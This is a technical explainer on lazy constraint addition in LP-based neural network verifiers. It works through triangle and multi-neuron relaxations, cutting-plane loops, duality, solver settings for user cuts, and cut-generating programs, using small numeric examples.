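# Lazy constraint addition in neural network verifiers

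## Linear programs for verification and the source of so many constraints

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set, whereas testing can only check inputs one at a time. Many verifiers use linear programming. They replace the network with a system of linear inequalities, called constraints, and use a solver to find the worst output that the constraints allow. Extra constraints can make the answer more precise, but they also slow the solver down. Lazy constraint addition manages this tradeoff by solving a small linear program first, then using the solution to identify which constraints are worth adding.

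Most of the networks being verified are ReLU networks, which alternate two kinds of layer. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to each result. An activation layer then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), y = max(0, x), to each neuron separately, where x is the neuron's input and y its output.

### From a robustness question to a linear program

The usual property to prove is robustness, which means that changing each pixel of a correctly classified image by at most some small amount ε never changes the network's answer. The network picks the class with the highest score, so for each wrong class, the verifier maximises that class's score minus the right class's score over all the allowed images. If every maximum is negative, the network is robust for that image. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has ten classes, so each image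 requires solving nine maximisation problems. Other properties can be verified the same way if someone can write down an objective that is positive only if the property fails.

The ReLUs make the exact maximum hard to compute. Each one is either active (y = x) or inactive (y = 0), so a network with n undecided ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations to check. As *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2022) points out, exact verifiers therefore take exponential time in the worst case, and they do not scale to larger networks. The alternative is to compute an upper bound on the maximum. A bound below zero proves the property, but a bound above zero is inconclusive because there may be a real counterexample or the bound may just be loose. Tightening the bound can therefore let a verifier prove more properties.

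The bound comes from a relaxation, meaning a set of linear constraints that every true behaviour of the network satisfies, along with some false ones. Affine layers lose nothing here, because they are linear equations already. Nor do neurons whose input keeps the same sign over all the allowed images, since for them y = x or y = 0 throughout. That leaves the unstable neurons, whose input can be either negative or positive. If a cheaper analysis has already shown that x lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, three inequalities hold:

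y ≥ 0

y ≥ x

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

These constraints enclose a triangle on a plot of y against x. Its two lower sides follow the ReLU, and its upper side is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). No linear constraints on a single ReLU can be tighter given only the range of its input. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) writes the full program in four lines, one for the affine equations and three for this triangle relaxation.

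*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, by Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, includes a toy network small enough to solve by hand. It has two inputs p and q (variables renamed here), each between −1 and 1, and two neurons with inputs x₁ = p + q and x₂ = p − q, which both range from −2 to 2. The output is y₁ + 2y₂, and the verifier has to show that it never exceeds 4. (Subtracting 4 gives an objective of the form above.) The claim is true, and the output reaches 4 at p = 1, q = −1.

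The upper sides of the two triangles are y₁ ≤ 1 + x₁/2 and y₂ ≤ 1 + x₂/2. Adding the first to twice the second gives

y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ 3 + x₁/2 + x₂ = 3 + 1.5p − 0.5q ≤ 5.

The solver returns 5 and the proof fails. Its solution has p = 1, q = −1, x₁ = 0, x₂ = 2, y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 2. These values match a correct run of the network except that y₁ should be 0, because a ReLU with input 0 outputs 0.

### The convex relaxation barrier

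Many verifiers solve the linear program only approximately, for speed, but Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) found in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that solving it exactly does little to prevent failures like this. They put the existing verifiers based on linear relaxations into one framework, then used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the framework's best relaxation exactly for a range of networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs. They compared the results with those of PGD, an attack that searches for a damaging change to the image. An image remains undecided if PGD cannot break it and no verifier can prove it safe. The exact solutions hardly reduced the share of undecided images, and Salman and colleagues concluded that the whole class of methods runs into an inherent barrier.

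The toy network shows where the looseness comes from. The triangle for y₁ depends only on the range of x₁, and the triangle for y₂ only on the range of x₂. But x₁ and x₂ are both built from p and q and cannot vary freely: |x₁| + |x₂| never exceeds 2, so the possible pairs fill a diamond and not the full square. When x₂ is 2, x₁ has to be 0. A constraint on both neurons together can use this:

2y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 2

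It is easy to check. If both neurons are active it says x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, which is one side of the diamond, and each of the other three combinations of active and inactive gives another side. The solver's false solution breaks it, since the left side comes to 6 and the right side to 4. With the new constraint in the program, half of it plus the triangle's upper bound on y₂ gives

y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ 2 + x₁/2 + x₂ = 2 + 1.5p − 0.5q ≤ 4,

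and the proof goes through.

In a real layer the losses multiply. According to Müller and colleagues, separate triangles describe a region whose volume exceeds that of the best joint relaxation by a factor exponential in the number of neurons. The error can grow again with each layer. Singh and colleagues measured the effect on an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons by computing a box guaranteed to contain all ten output scores. The box's volume was about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with triangles, 5.1 × 10⁷ with constraints on pairs of neurons, and 3.0 × 10⁵ with constraints on triples. Because the box has ten dimensions, these reductions mean that pairs shorten a typical side by a factor of about five, and triples by about eight. On the first 100 test regions for a small convolutional network, their verifier could prove 20 with triangles and 35 with joint constraints.

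Joint constraints also have limits. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, proved a limit on even the most precise single-neuron relaxations, and *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) extends it to multi-neuron relaxations. In practice, the gain from joint constraints depends on what the verifier can establish about the neurons' inputs. If it has only a separate range for each input, the joint relaxation is exactly the product of the triangles, and grouping neurons adds no precision.

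### Multi-neuron and multi-input constraints

The inequality that made the toy proof succeed is a multi-neuron constraint, meaning a linear inequality over the inputs and outputs of two or more neurons in the same layer. A multi-input constraint can also improve on the triangle, but it involves only one neuron's output. It bounds that output using the individual outputs of the preceding layer, whereas the triangle first combines them into the single number x.

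The toy network has examples of these too. Since y₁ = max(0, p + q) and neither p nor q exceeds 1, y₁ ≤ 1 + p and y₁ ≤ 1 + q. At the false solution q is −1, so the second inequality forces y₁ down to 0. Similarly, y₂ ≤ 1 + p and y₂ ≤ 1 − q. Adding three of the four inequalities gives y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ (1 + q) + (1 + p) + (1 − q) = 3 + p ≤ 4. This proves the same bound using only inequalities that each involve a single neuron.

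Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, derived the tightest relaxation of this kind for a neuron whose inputs each have their own range. An earlier form of the result, which *Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program* (2024) sets out, shows how large the family is. Let the neuron compute max(0, w₁a₁ + … + wₘaₘ + b) from the preceding outputs a₁ to aₘ, let Lᵢ and Uᵢ be the lower and upper limits of aᵢ (swapped if wᵢ is negative), and let z be an extra variable that is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not. Then for every subset S of the inputs,

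y ≤ Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − z)) + (b + Σ wᵢUᵢ)z,

where the first sum runs over the inputs in S and the second over the rest. A linear program lets z take any value from 0 to 1. For y₁ in the toy network there are two inputs and so four subsets. The subset {p} gives y₁ ≤ 1 + p and {q} gives y₁ ≤ 1 + q. The empty set and the full set give y₁ ≤ 2z and y₁ ≤ p + q + 2(1 − z), and averaging those two recovers the triangle's upper side. A neuron with 100 inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, about 10³⁰.

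Papers classify these constraints inconsistently. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues call their relaxation "single-neuron" because each inequality contains one neuron's output. Müller and colleagues list the same work among "multi-neuron" methods because it captures dependencies that the triangle misses, and *ReLU Hull Approximation* (Ma, Li and Bai, 2024) also lists it there. The distinction between multi-neuron and multi-input constraints matters for lazy addition because it determines the form of the candidate pool, the set of valid constraints that a verifier could add. Multi-neuron constraints have to be computed group by group, which takes some work, but they can then be stored in a list. Multi-input constraints come from a formula that is easy to write down, but there are too many of them for any computer to list.

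### How kPoly and PRIMA generate multi-neuron constraints

Singh and colleagues built the verifier kPoly on constraints over small groups of neurons, and Müller and colleagues extended the idea in PRIMA. The two verifiers follow much the same steps.

kPoly and PRIMA first choose groups of k neurons from a layer, because treating the whole layer at once would be computationally infeasible. kPoly's groups are mostly disjoint, while PRIMA uses many overlapping groups, usually of three or four neurons.

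For each group, the verifier then describes which combinations of inputs can occur together. Finding the exact set takes too much computation, so the verifier uses upper limits on sums in which each input has coefficient −1, 0 or 1. For two neurons, this means upper and lower limits on x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, eight in all. A group of k neurons has 3ᵏ − 1 limits, which is 26 for three neurons and 80 for four. The resulting shape is called an octahedron. All the useful information about how the inputs depend on each other enters at this step, through the sums that involve more than one input. The limits come from a fast verifier such as DeepPoly, which pushes simple linear bounds through the network layer by layer.

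Next the verifier cuts the octahedron along the planes where an input is zero. This gives up to 2ᵏ pieces, and within each piece every ReLU in the group is either y = x or y = 0. The verifier can therefore lift each piece exactly from the k-dimensional space of inputs into the 2k-dimensional space of inputs and outputs.

The last step is to take the convex hull of the lifted pieces, the smallest convex region containing all of them. Each flat face of the hull gives a linear inequality over the group's inputs and outputs, and these inequalities are the multi-neuron constraints. Together, the constraints from all the groups form the relaxation of the layer.

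Müller and colleagues work through a two-neuron case in which the octahedron is the toy network's diamond with the top cut off at x₂ = 1.2. The hull has six faces. Four are y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ ≥ x₁, y₂ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ x₂. The fifth, y₂ ≤ 0.375x₂ + 0.75, is the upper side of the triangle for y₂. The sixth is again 2y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 2, the only inequality of the six that the triangle relaxation did not already contain.

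kPoly computes the hull exactly, but the computation grows exponentially with k, so it has to limit the work. In one setting it picks k so that it needs at most 500 three-neuron hulls, and it approximates groups of five by combining the hulls of the triples inside them. PRIMA instead computes a slightly larger region in polynomial time. This region is still safe for proofs because it excludes no true behaviour, and the time saved lets PRIMA handle many more groups.

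### How many constraints there are

Computing hulls faster shifts the difficulty to solving a linear program with many constraints. Müller and colleagues give figures for a small MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, known as 5×100. To verify a single image on it, PRIMA processed about 360 groups of three neurons and produced an average of 44 constraints per group, or roughly 16,000 in total. Exact hulls would have averaged 156 faces each, or about 56,000 constraints in total. The triangle relaxation of the same network needs at most 1,500.

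Most of the extra 40,000 constraints seem to have added very little precision. PRIMA's regions were only about 5% larger in volume than the exact hulls, while the triangles' regions were about four times as large. Volume is an indirect measure, since a verifier needs a low bound in one particular direction, but the proof counts also suggest little benefit. Of the first 100 test images, the triangle relaxation proved 21, PRIMA's constraints 28, and the exact hulls also 28. Past some point, adding constraints can even reduce the number of proofs. When PRIMA also used linear programs to tighten the ranges of individual neurons, the smaller set proved 55 images and the larger set 52, a difference Müller and colleagues attribute partly to fewer solver timeouts with the smaller set.

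Later hull methods have cut the numbers again. Ma and colleagues built a tool called WraLU, which keeps the hull's lower faces exactly and adds one upper face for each constraint on the group's inputs, so the size of the output is known in advance. They compared it with the alternatives on randomly generated input regions:

| Mean constraints per group | 2 neurons | 3 neurons | 4 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
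| Triangle relaxation | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| WraLU | 16 | 39 | 80 |
| PRIMA's hull method | 12.3 | 52.8 | 281.8 |
| Exact hull | 12.5 | 393.5 | 38,034.5 |

Random regions give more complicated exact hulls than the octahedra of the 5×100 network did (a mean of 394 faces for three neurons, against 156), so the bottom row probably overstates what a verifier would encounter. In one test run of PRIMA on a network of 110 neurons, the 6,770 three-neuron groups yielded 322,726 constraints with PRIMA's own method, or about 48 per group. With WraLU they yielded 175,783, or about 26 per group, which is the number of limits that define a three-dimensional octahedron. WraLU's successor, WraAct, also covers other activation functions. Ma, Wang and Bai (2025) report in *Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions* that WraAct produces half as many constraints as PRIMA's method on average and can handle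 groups of up to eight neurons in under ten seconds.

Halving the number of constraints helps but leaves very many, because the number of groups grows with the network and larger groups have more faces. Ma and colleagues counted the constraints over 100 test images for an MNIST network with eight hidden layers and 1,610 neurons, using groups of four. PRIMA's method produced 40.3 million and WraLU produced 15.4 million, so even WraLU averaged more than 150,000 per image. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) still computes such bounds for only a few neurons, citing the computation needed to do so for every neuron.

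PRIMA first tries DeepPoly's fast bounds on each image and turns to multi-neuron constraints only if those bounds fail. It then adds the constraints eagerly, generating them for every group in every activation layer and putting them all into the linear program before the solver starts. Müller and colleagues found that on larger networks the bottleneck then shifts from computing hulls to solving that program.

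## The basic loop and why it can keep the full bound

Lazy addition starts with the triangle relaxation and keeps the candidate pool outside the solver. The linear program inside the solver at any moment is the restricted program. The full program would contain every candidate in the pool, and the verifier never builds it. The method is a loop:

1. Solve the restricted program. The solver returns an upper bound and a solution, which gives a value to every input and every neuron.
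2. Test the candidates at that solution. Any candidate that the solution does not satisfy is a violated constraint.
3. Add violated constraints to the restricted program and go back to step 1, starting the solver from its previous state.

The loop ends when step 2 finds nothing, or earlier if the bound or the solution has already settled the question.

Step 2 is called separation. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) defines it as finding a valid inequality that a given point violates, or certifying that there is none. Separation does not always need a list of the candidates, because for multi-input constraints a fast rule finds the most violated one without going through all the subsets.

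Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built the loop into a verifier called OptC2V, with the multi-input constraints as its pool. To bound a neuron, OptC2V solves the triangle program, adds the most violated inequality for each preceding neuron, and solves again. It does this three times. They tested it on the first 1,000 MNIST test images, excluding those the network misclassified. On a network called 6×100, the triangle program alone proved 201 images robust and OptC2V proved 429. No verifier could have proved more than 842, because an attack made the network misclassify the rest.

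### Origins in the travelling-salesman problem

The loop comes from *Solution of a Large-Scale Traveling-Salesman Problem*, in which Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson (1954) looked for the shortest tour through 49 American cities, a problem they reduced to 42 cities. Each pair of cities has a variable that is 1 if the tour uses the link between them and 0 if not. A linear program can easily require the variables for the links at each city to add up to 2, but a set of separate smaller tours also meets that requirement. Ruling these out means requiring the variables for the links between any group of cities and the rest to add up to at least 2. There are more than two trillion ways to divide 42 cities into two groups.

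Dantzig and colleagues imposed such a condition only after a solution had broken it. According to a University of Waterloo account, cities 1, 2, 41 and 42 form an island in the first solution, so the first new constraint forbids it. Six more constraints of the same kind and then two of a more complicated kind bring the total to nine, and the next solution is a tour. Dantzig and colleagues were surprised to need "only a trivial number of the many possible restraints".

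Their hand calculation differed from the loop in adding a constraint whenever a step of the solver reached a point that was not a tour, without waiting for the optimum, as Chvátal and Cook (2010) explain in their introduction to a reprint of the paper. Chvátal and Cook also note that the method works however many constraints a complete description has, as long as a violated one can be found whenever one exists.

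In 1960 J. E. Kelley applied the same loop to regions with curved boundaries, which no finite list of linear constraints describes exactly. *On the Relation between the Extended Supporting Hyperplane Algorithm and Kelley's Cutting Plane Algorithm* (Serrano, Schwarz and Gleixner, 2019) describes an algorithm that solves a linear program over a box, adds a linear approximation of each curved constraint that the solution violates, and repeats until the largest violation is below a tolerance. If the region is the disc x² + y² ≤ 1 and the current solution is (3/2, 3/2), the new constraint is x + y ≤ 11/6, or about 1.83. The largest value of x + y on the disc is about 1.41, so one round is not enough, but Kelley proved that the solutions converge to the optimum.

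### A three-neuron example

A small extension of the toy network from Singh and colleagues shows the loop choosing between candidates. The inputs are u and v, each between −1 and 1 (so u is an input here, not an upper limit). There are three neurons, with yᵢ = max(0, xᵢ):

x₁ = u + v

x₂ = u − v

x₃ = u

The verifier has to bound y₁ + y₂, whose true maximum is 2. The sum is 2u if both neurons are active, and u + v or u − v if only one is. None of these can exceed 2, and the sum equals 2 at u = 1, v = 1.

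Let the pool hold three candidates:

A: (2y₁ − x₁) + (2y₂ − x₂) ≤ 2

B: (2y₁ − x₁) − (2y₃ − x₃) ≤ 1

C: (2y₂ − x₂) − (2y₃ − x₃) ≤ 1

All three candidates are valid, which follows from the identity 2y − x = |x| for any ReLU, active or inactive. Candidate A is a rearrangement of the toy network's joint constraint and is equivalent to |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 2, the same diamond as before. Candidate B means that |u + v| − |u| ≤ 1, which holds because adding v to u changes its absolute value by at most |v|. The same argument covers C.

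The triangles do not imply any of the three constraints. For example, they allow u = v = 0 with y₁ = y₂ = 1 and y₃ = 0, and at that point the left sides of B and C are both 2. It would therefore be reasonable to include all three in an eager verifier.

The lazy verifier begins with the triangles. The first two neurons have the same upper sides as in the toy network, and adding them gives

y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = 2 + u ≤ 3.

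The solver returns 3. The bound requires u = 1 but v cancels out, so there are many optimal solutions. Suppose the solver picks v = 1, with y₁ = 2, y₂ = 1 and y₃ = 1. Only y₂ is false, since x₂ = 0 and the real neuron would output 0. At this solution the left side of A is 4, twice its limit, so the verifier adds A. Half of A now gives

y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = 1 + u ≤ 2.

One solution of the new program has u = 1, v = 1, y₁ = 2, y₂ = 0 and y₃ = 1, which is what the network computes for that input.

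| Candidate | Limit | Left side in round 1 | Left side in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The loop never adds B or C, because every optimal solution in both rounds has u = 1 and no solution with u = 1 can violate either constraint. At u = 1, the triangle for the third neuron forces y₃ to be 1, so 2y₃ − x₃ = 1. The triangles also keep 2y₁ − x₁ and 2y₂ − x₂ at or below 2. The loop therefore ends after adding one of the three constraints, and its bound is the true maximum.

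### Soundness and the full bound

Every round of the loop gives a sound bound, including rounds in which many candidates are still violated. Each true behaviour of the network satisfies every candidate, so it is feasible in the full program. Anything feasible in the full program is also feasible in the restricted program, which has the same constraints with some left out. A maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller, so

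true maximum ≤ full bound ≤ restricted bound.

A verifier can therefore stop after any round and still have a valid bound. OptC2V stops after at most three rounds, so its bound may be above that of the full program.

If the current solution violates no candidate, the restricted bound equals the full bound. The solution is then feasible in the full program, so the full program's maximum is at least the solution's objective value, which is the restricted bound. By the inequalities above, it is also at most the restricted bound. This argument needs an exact test of all the candidates. If the verifier searches only part of the pool and finds no violation, the rest may still contain one, although the bound is still sound.

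If the pool is finite, the loop must end, because each round adds at least one violated constraint, which cannot already be in the program. This guarantee has little practical value for a pool of 2¹⁰⁰ constraints, since the number of rounds can be finite and still too large to complete. Chvátal and Cook make the same point about cutting planes in general.

Adding a violated constraint excludes the current solution, but it may not lower the bound, because another solution may be just as good. Suppose the pool in the example contained the multi-input constraints y₂ ≤ 1 − v and y₁ ≤ 1 + v instead of A. The first solution has v = 1 and y₂ = 1, so it violates y₂ ≤ 1 − v. When the verifier adds that constraint, the solver can move to v = −1 with y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 2, and the bound is still 3. This solution violates y₁ ≤ 1 + v, and the bound falls to 2 only when the program includes both constraints.

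### Weak duality and the size of a proof

Each bound in the example came from adding constraints together with suitable weights, and the same method works for any linear program. First substitute the affine equations away, which leaves only the free variables: the network's inputs and the outputs of its unstable neurons. Let t be the vector of their values, c·t the objective, and aᵢ·t ≤ bᵢ the constraints, including the limits on the inputs. Now choose a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for each constraint so that the weighted left sides add up to the objective, meaning Σ λᵢaᵢ = c. For every feasible t,

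c·t = Σ λᵢ(aᵢ·t) ≤ Σ λᵢbᵢ.

This is weak duality. The right side does not depend on t, so it is an upper bound on the objective, and the multipliers are a proof of it. The proof does not use constraints whose multiplier is zero. In the first round of the example, the two upper triangle sides and the limit u ≤ 1 each have multiplier 1, so the bound is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. In the second round, A has multiplier 1/2 and u ≤ 1 has multiplier 1, so the bound is 1 + 1 = 2.

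The multipliers do not have to be optimal for the bound to be valid. In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) use solvers that work on the multipliers directly, so they can stop at any point and still have a valid bound. A feasible solution of the linear program guarantees a valid bound only at the optimum, because before then a better solution may exist.

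Weak duality also explains why the solver need not start from scratch after adding a constraint. The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, keeps track of its position with a basis, which is a set of constraints, as many as there are free variables, that together fix the current solution. A newly added constraint makes the old solution infeasible, but the old multipliers still prove the old bound if the new constraint gets a multiplier of zero. A version of the method called dual simplex can start from those multipliers. It exchanges constraints in the basis one at a time, keeps a valid proof throughout, and never raises the bound. In the example, a single exchange raises A's multiplier from 0 to 1/2, reduces those of the two triangle sides from 1 to 0, and lowers the bound from 3 to 2.

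Tjandraatmadja and colleagues chose dual simplex for OptC2V because it was faster on their linear programs. They also started each solve from the previous basis, and found that solves were generally faster after adding constraints. Whether this saves more time than the extra rounds take depends on the network and the pool.

By strong duality, the best multipliers give exactly the optimal value of the linear program. At least one optimal proof uses no more constraints than there are free variables.

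To prove this, let n be the number of free variables, and suppose that an optimal proof gives positive multipliers to more than n constraints. Each vector aᵢ has n entries, so more than n of them must be linearly dependent, meaning that there are numbers dᵢ, not all zero, with Σ dᵢaᵢ = 0. Adding a small multiple of these numbers to the multipliers leaves Σ λᵢaᵢ equal to c, so the result is still a proof. The bound also stays the same, because if a small step in one direction raised it, the opposite step would lower it below the optimum, which is impossible. We can therefore keep moving in a direction that shrinks at least one multiplier until one reaches zero, which removes its constraint from the proof. Repeating this leaves at most n constraints.

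A program with only those constraints would give the same bound as the full program, because the same multipliers would still prove it. In the example there are five free variables (u, v and the three outputs), and the final proof uses just two constraints. For the 5×100 network on which Müller and colleagues counted constraints, the free variables are 784 pixels and at most 500 ReLU outputs. Some optimal proof therefore needs at most 1,284 constraints in total, while PRIMA generated about 16,000 multi-neuron constraints per image. The 1,284 also include one limit for each pixel whose coefficient does not cancel out in the proof, as well as some triangle constraints.

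We cannot use the theorem to identify the useful constraints before the solver has found them. These constraints can also differ between objectives, so the nine wrong classes for an MNIST image may need nine different sets. The loop may also add constraints that lower the bound for a round or two but end up with a multiplier of zero.

The multipliers also limit the error from stopping slightly early. Solvers work with rounded numbers, so the loop stops when no candidate exceeds its limit by more than some tolerance ε. If we apply the multipliers from an optimal proof for the full program to the current solution, each constraint already in the restricted program contributes at most λᵢbᵢ, and each missing one at most λᵢ(bᵢ + ε). The restricted bound is therefore above the full bound by at most ε times the sum of the missing constraints' multipliers. In round 1 of the example, the solution exceeded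 A's limit by 2. A's multiplier is 1/2, so the gap can be at most 1, which is the actual difference between 3 and 2.

### When to stop

A verifier usually needs a yes or no answer rather than the full bound, so it can stop as soon as the bound on its objective is at or below zero. Suppose the property in the three-neuron example is y₁ + y₂ ≤ 3, which makes the objective y₁ + y₂ − 3. The first bound is then 0, so the triangles are enough to prove the property. There is no need to add A, even though the solution still violates it.

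The solution can also provide a counterexample that disproves the property. Its neuron values may differ from what the network computes, but its input is valid, so the verifier can run the network on it. If the property is y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1.9, the first solution gives the input u = 1, v = 1. The network outputs 2 there, so the property is false. Adding constraints could not have proved it, since no sound bound on y₁ + y₂ can go below 2. Verifiers also search for counterexamples separately, and De Palma and colleagues list random sampling and gradient-based attacks such as PGD as the typical methods.

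The remaining reason to stop is that the solution violates no candidate. The bound then equals the full bound, but it may still be above zero. Suppose the property is y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 and the pool contains only B and C. The first solution satisfies both, so the loop ends at once with a bound of 3 on the sum, or 1 on the objective. Running the network at u = 1, v = 1 gives a sum of exactly 2, which is not a counterexample, so the verifier cannot decide the property with this pool even though the property is true.

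The verifier can then report that the property is undecided, look for other kinds of constraint, or use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. A larger pool of constraints does not always help, because multi-neuron relaxations also have limits. But *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* proves that dividing the input region into suitable convex pieces can restore exactness, so splitting can succeed where adding constraints fails.

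### User cuts and lazy constraints

Solver manuals use the term "lazy constraint" for something different, and a verifier that follows the name may get no benefit from its constraints. The term belongs to mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Anderson and colleagues use such a program to represent ReLUs exactly. One of their examples is a neuron that computes y = max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1.5) from inputs between 0 and 1. With the on-off variable z from the multi-input formula, now restricted to 0 or 1, the neuron becomes

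y ≥ 0

y ≥ a₁ + a₂ − 1.5

y ≤ a₁ + a₂ − 1.5z

y ≤ 0.5z

A solver first ignores the whole-number requirement and then imposes it by branch and bound. Until then, z can be 1/2, which allows y = 0.25 at a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0, where the true output is 0. The inequality y ≤ a₂/2 excludes this false solution without excluding any true ones.

An inequality like this is a user cut. Gurobi's manual page *Lazy* explains that user cuts may not exclude any solution that meets the whole-number requirement. They are redundant, so the solver can skip them, but it has to enforce lazy constraints because they are an essential part of the model. The conditions that forbid separate loops in the travelling-salesman problem are lazy constraints, because without them a solver could return several disconnected loops. AIMMS's *User Cuts and Lazy Constraints* points out that both kinds allow the solver to start with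 a small model and enlarge it, which may be why people confuse them. A simple test, given in the Gurobi forum thread *Difference between addLazy and addCut in Callbacks*, is that the final answer will still be correct if the solver leaves out a violated user cut.

Multi-neuron and multi-input constraints pass this test. In the exact encoding, every solution with whole-number values of z is a true run of the network, and every true run satisfies these constraints. Adding them can therefore change the bound from a linear program but not the exact answer.

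The label determines when the solver checks a constraint. According to a lecture by Harb (2026) in *CS498*, a course at the University of Illinois, a branch-and-bound solver checks lazy constraints when it finds a whole-number solution, and can look for user cuts when it solves a linear program and gets fractional values. IBM's *IloCplex LazyConstraintCallbackI* describes much the same timing in the CPLEX solver, which calls the user's code for lazy constraints when it has a candidate feasible solution to test or when the linear program is unbounded.

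When a multi-neuron constraint is marked as lazy, the solver tests it against whole-number solutions. These are true runs of the network and never violate the constraint, so the solver never adds it to the program and it tightens nothing. Setting Gurobi's `Lazy` attribute to 1 or 2 has this effect. A value of 3 also adds constraints that exclude the fractional solution at the start of the search. The appropriate value is −1, which marks the constraint as a user cut and lets Gurobi add it at any point in the search. Anderson and colleagues report that their exact encoding, with a few rounds of separation for such cuts, sped up Gurobi by orders of magnitude on verification problems.

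None of these settings helps a verifier that solves only linear programs, because the attribute affects only mixed-integer models. According to Gurobi's support page, lazy constraints aren't available for models without integer variables. Its advice is to wait for the solver to finish or stop it by hand, then add the new constraints and start solving again. A verifier based on linear programming therefore has to run the loop itself.

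## Finding a violated constraint

How a verifier finds a violated constraint depends on the form of its candidate pool. PRIMA's constraints form a list, so the verifier can check them one by one. The exact hull of a larger group of neurons can have too many faces to list, but a small linear program can test whether a solution lies in the hull without listing them. One neuron may have 10³⁰ multi-input constraints, but a short calculation finds the most violated one.

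### Scanning a stored list

A constraint on three neurons involves three inputs and three outputs, so it has at most six coefficients. To test it, the verifier multiplies each coefficient by the corresponding value in the current solution, adds the results and compares the sum with the limit. Testing all of the 16,000 or so constraints that PRIMA generates per image on the 5×100 network takes about 96,000 multiplications. Running the network once on an image takes more, about 119,000, or one for each weight.

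Larger pools still take little time to scan. The largest pool in the earlier counts had about 400,000 constraints per image, on groups of four neurons. Each constraint has eight coefficients, so a scan needs 3.2 million multiplications, which take an ordinary processor a few milliseconds. A scan also determines exactly whether any constraint in the pool is violated, which the loop needs to reach the full bound.

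Computing the constraints takes longer than searching them for a violated one. Müller and colleagues report that the standard hull computation takes several minutes for one group of four neurons, while PRIMA's approximation takes less than 50 milliseconds. For the groups of three on the 5×100 network, PRIMA's method was about 200 times faster than the exact one. A lazy verifier that scans a list must still compute the constraints for every group in it, so it saves time only in solving the linear program.

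### Testing a group without listing its faces

The cut-generating linear program, a tool from integer programming, avoids the list. Egon Balas developed it from his work in the 1970s on sets made of several separate pieces. A group of k neurons gives such a set, with one piece for each of the 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive neurons.

An inequality is valid for the group's hull if it holds on every piece. It holds on a piece if some weighted sum of that piece's constraints implies it, by the weak-duality argument of the previous section. The unknowns in Balas's program are therefore the coefficients and limit of the new inequality, and a set of multipliers for each piece that shows the inequality holds there. The program maximises the amount by which the current solution violates the inequality. A positive maximum gives a violated constraint, and a maximum of zero means the solution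 lies in the hull. *On optimizing over lift-and-project closures* (2010) uses the program as a membership test in this way for sets with two pieces.

*Disjunctive cuts in Mixed-Integer Conic Optimization* (2019) points out that the program's size grows in proportion to the number of pieces. With three neurons, each of the eight pieces has 26 octahedron limits, three sign conditions and three equations that fix the outputs, so the program has 256 multipliers, plus seven unknowns for the inequality itself. With four neurons, the program has 1,417 unknowns in total, whereas the exact hulls of random four-neuron regions had about 38,000 faces on average.

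There is a simpler version if the verifier knows the vertices of the pieces. An inequality that holds at every vertex holds on the whole hull, so the program needs no multipliers, only one row per vertex. In the toy network, the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 2 splits into four triangles that meet at the origin. With the correct outputs filled in, the triangles have five distinct vertices:

| x₁ | x₂ | y₁ | y₂ |
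|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The triangle relaxation's false solution was x₁ = 0, x₂ = 2, y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 2. Every point of the hull is a weighted average of the five vertices. One vertex has x₂ = 2 and the other four have less, so an average with x₂ = 2 must put all its weight on that vertex, where y₁ = 0. The false solution has y₁ = 1, so it lies outside the hull.

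To get a constraint from this, the program needs some rule that fixes the scale, called a normalisation. Otherwise it could double all the coefficients and the limit, and so double the violation, forever. Suppose each coefficient has to lie between −1 and 1. The largest possible violation is then 1, but more than one inequality achieves it:

y₁ + y₂ − x₁/2 − x₂/2 ≤ 1

y₁ + y₂ + x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4

The first is the joint constraint divided by two, and it lowers the toy network's bound from 5 to 4. The second is also valid, and the false solution violates it by the same amount, but it lowers the bound only to 4.5. A solver could return either. *Disjunctive cuts in Mixed-Integer Conic Optimization* mentions several studies that found that the normalisation greatly affects the quality of the resulting constraints.

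The vertex version can also be faster. *Monoidal strengthening of simple V-polyhedral disjunctive cuts* (2023) cites experiments by Perregaard and Balas on sets with 16 pieces, the number that four neurons produce. The vertex version was about ten times faster than the cut-generating program in those experiments, provided that the separation step used a lazy loop of its own, adding rows only as needed.

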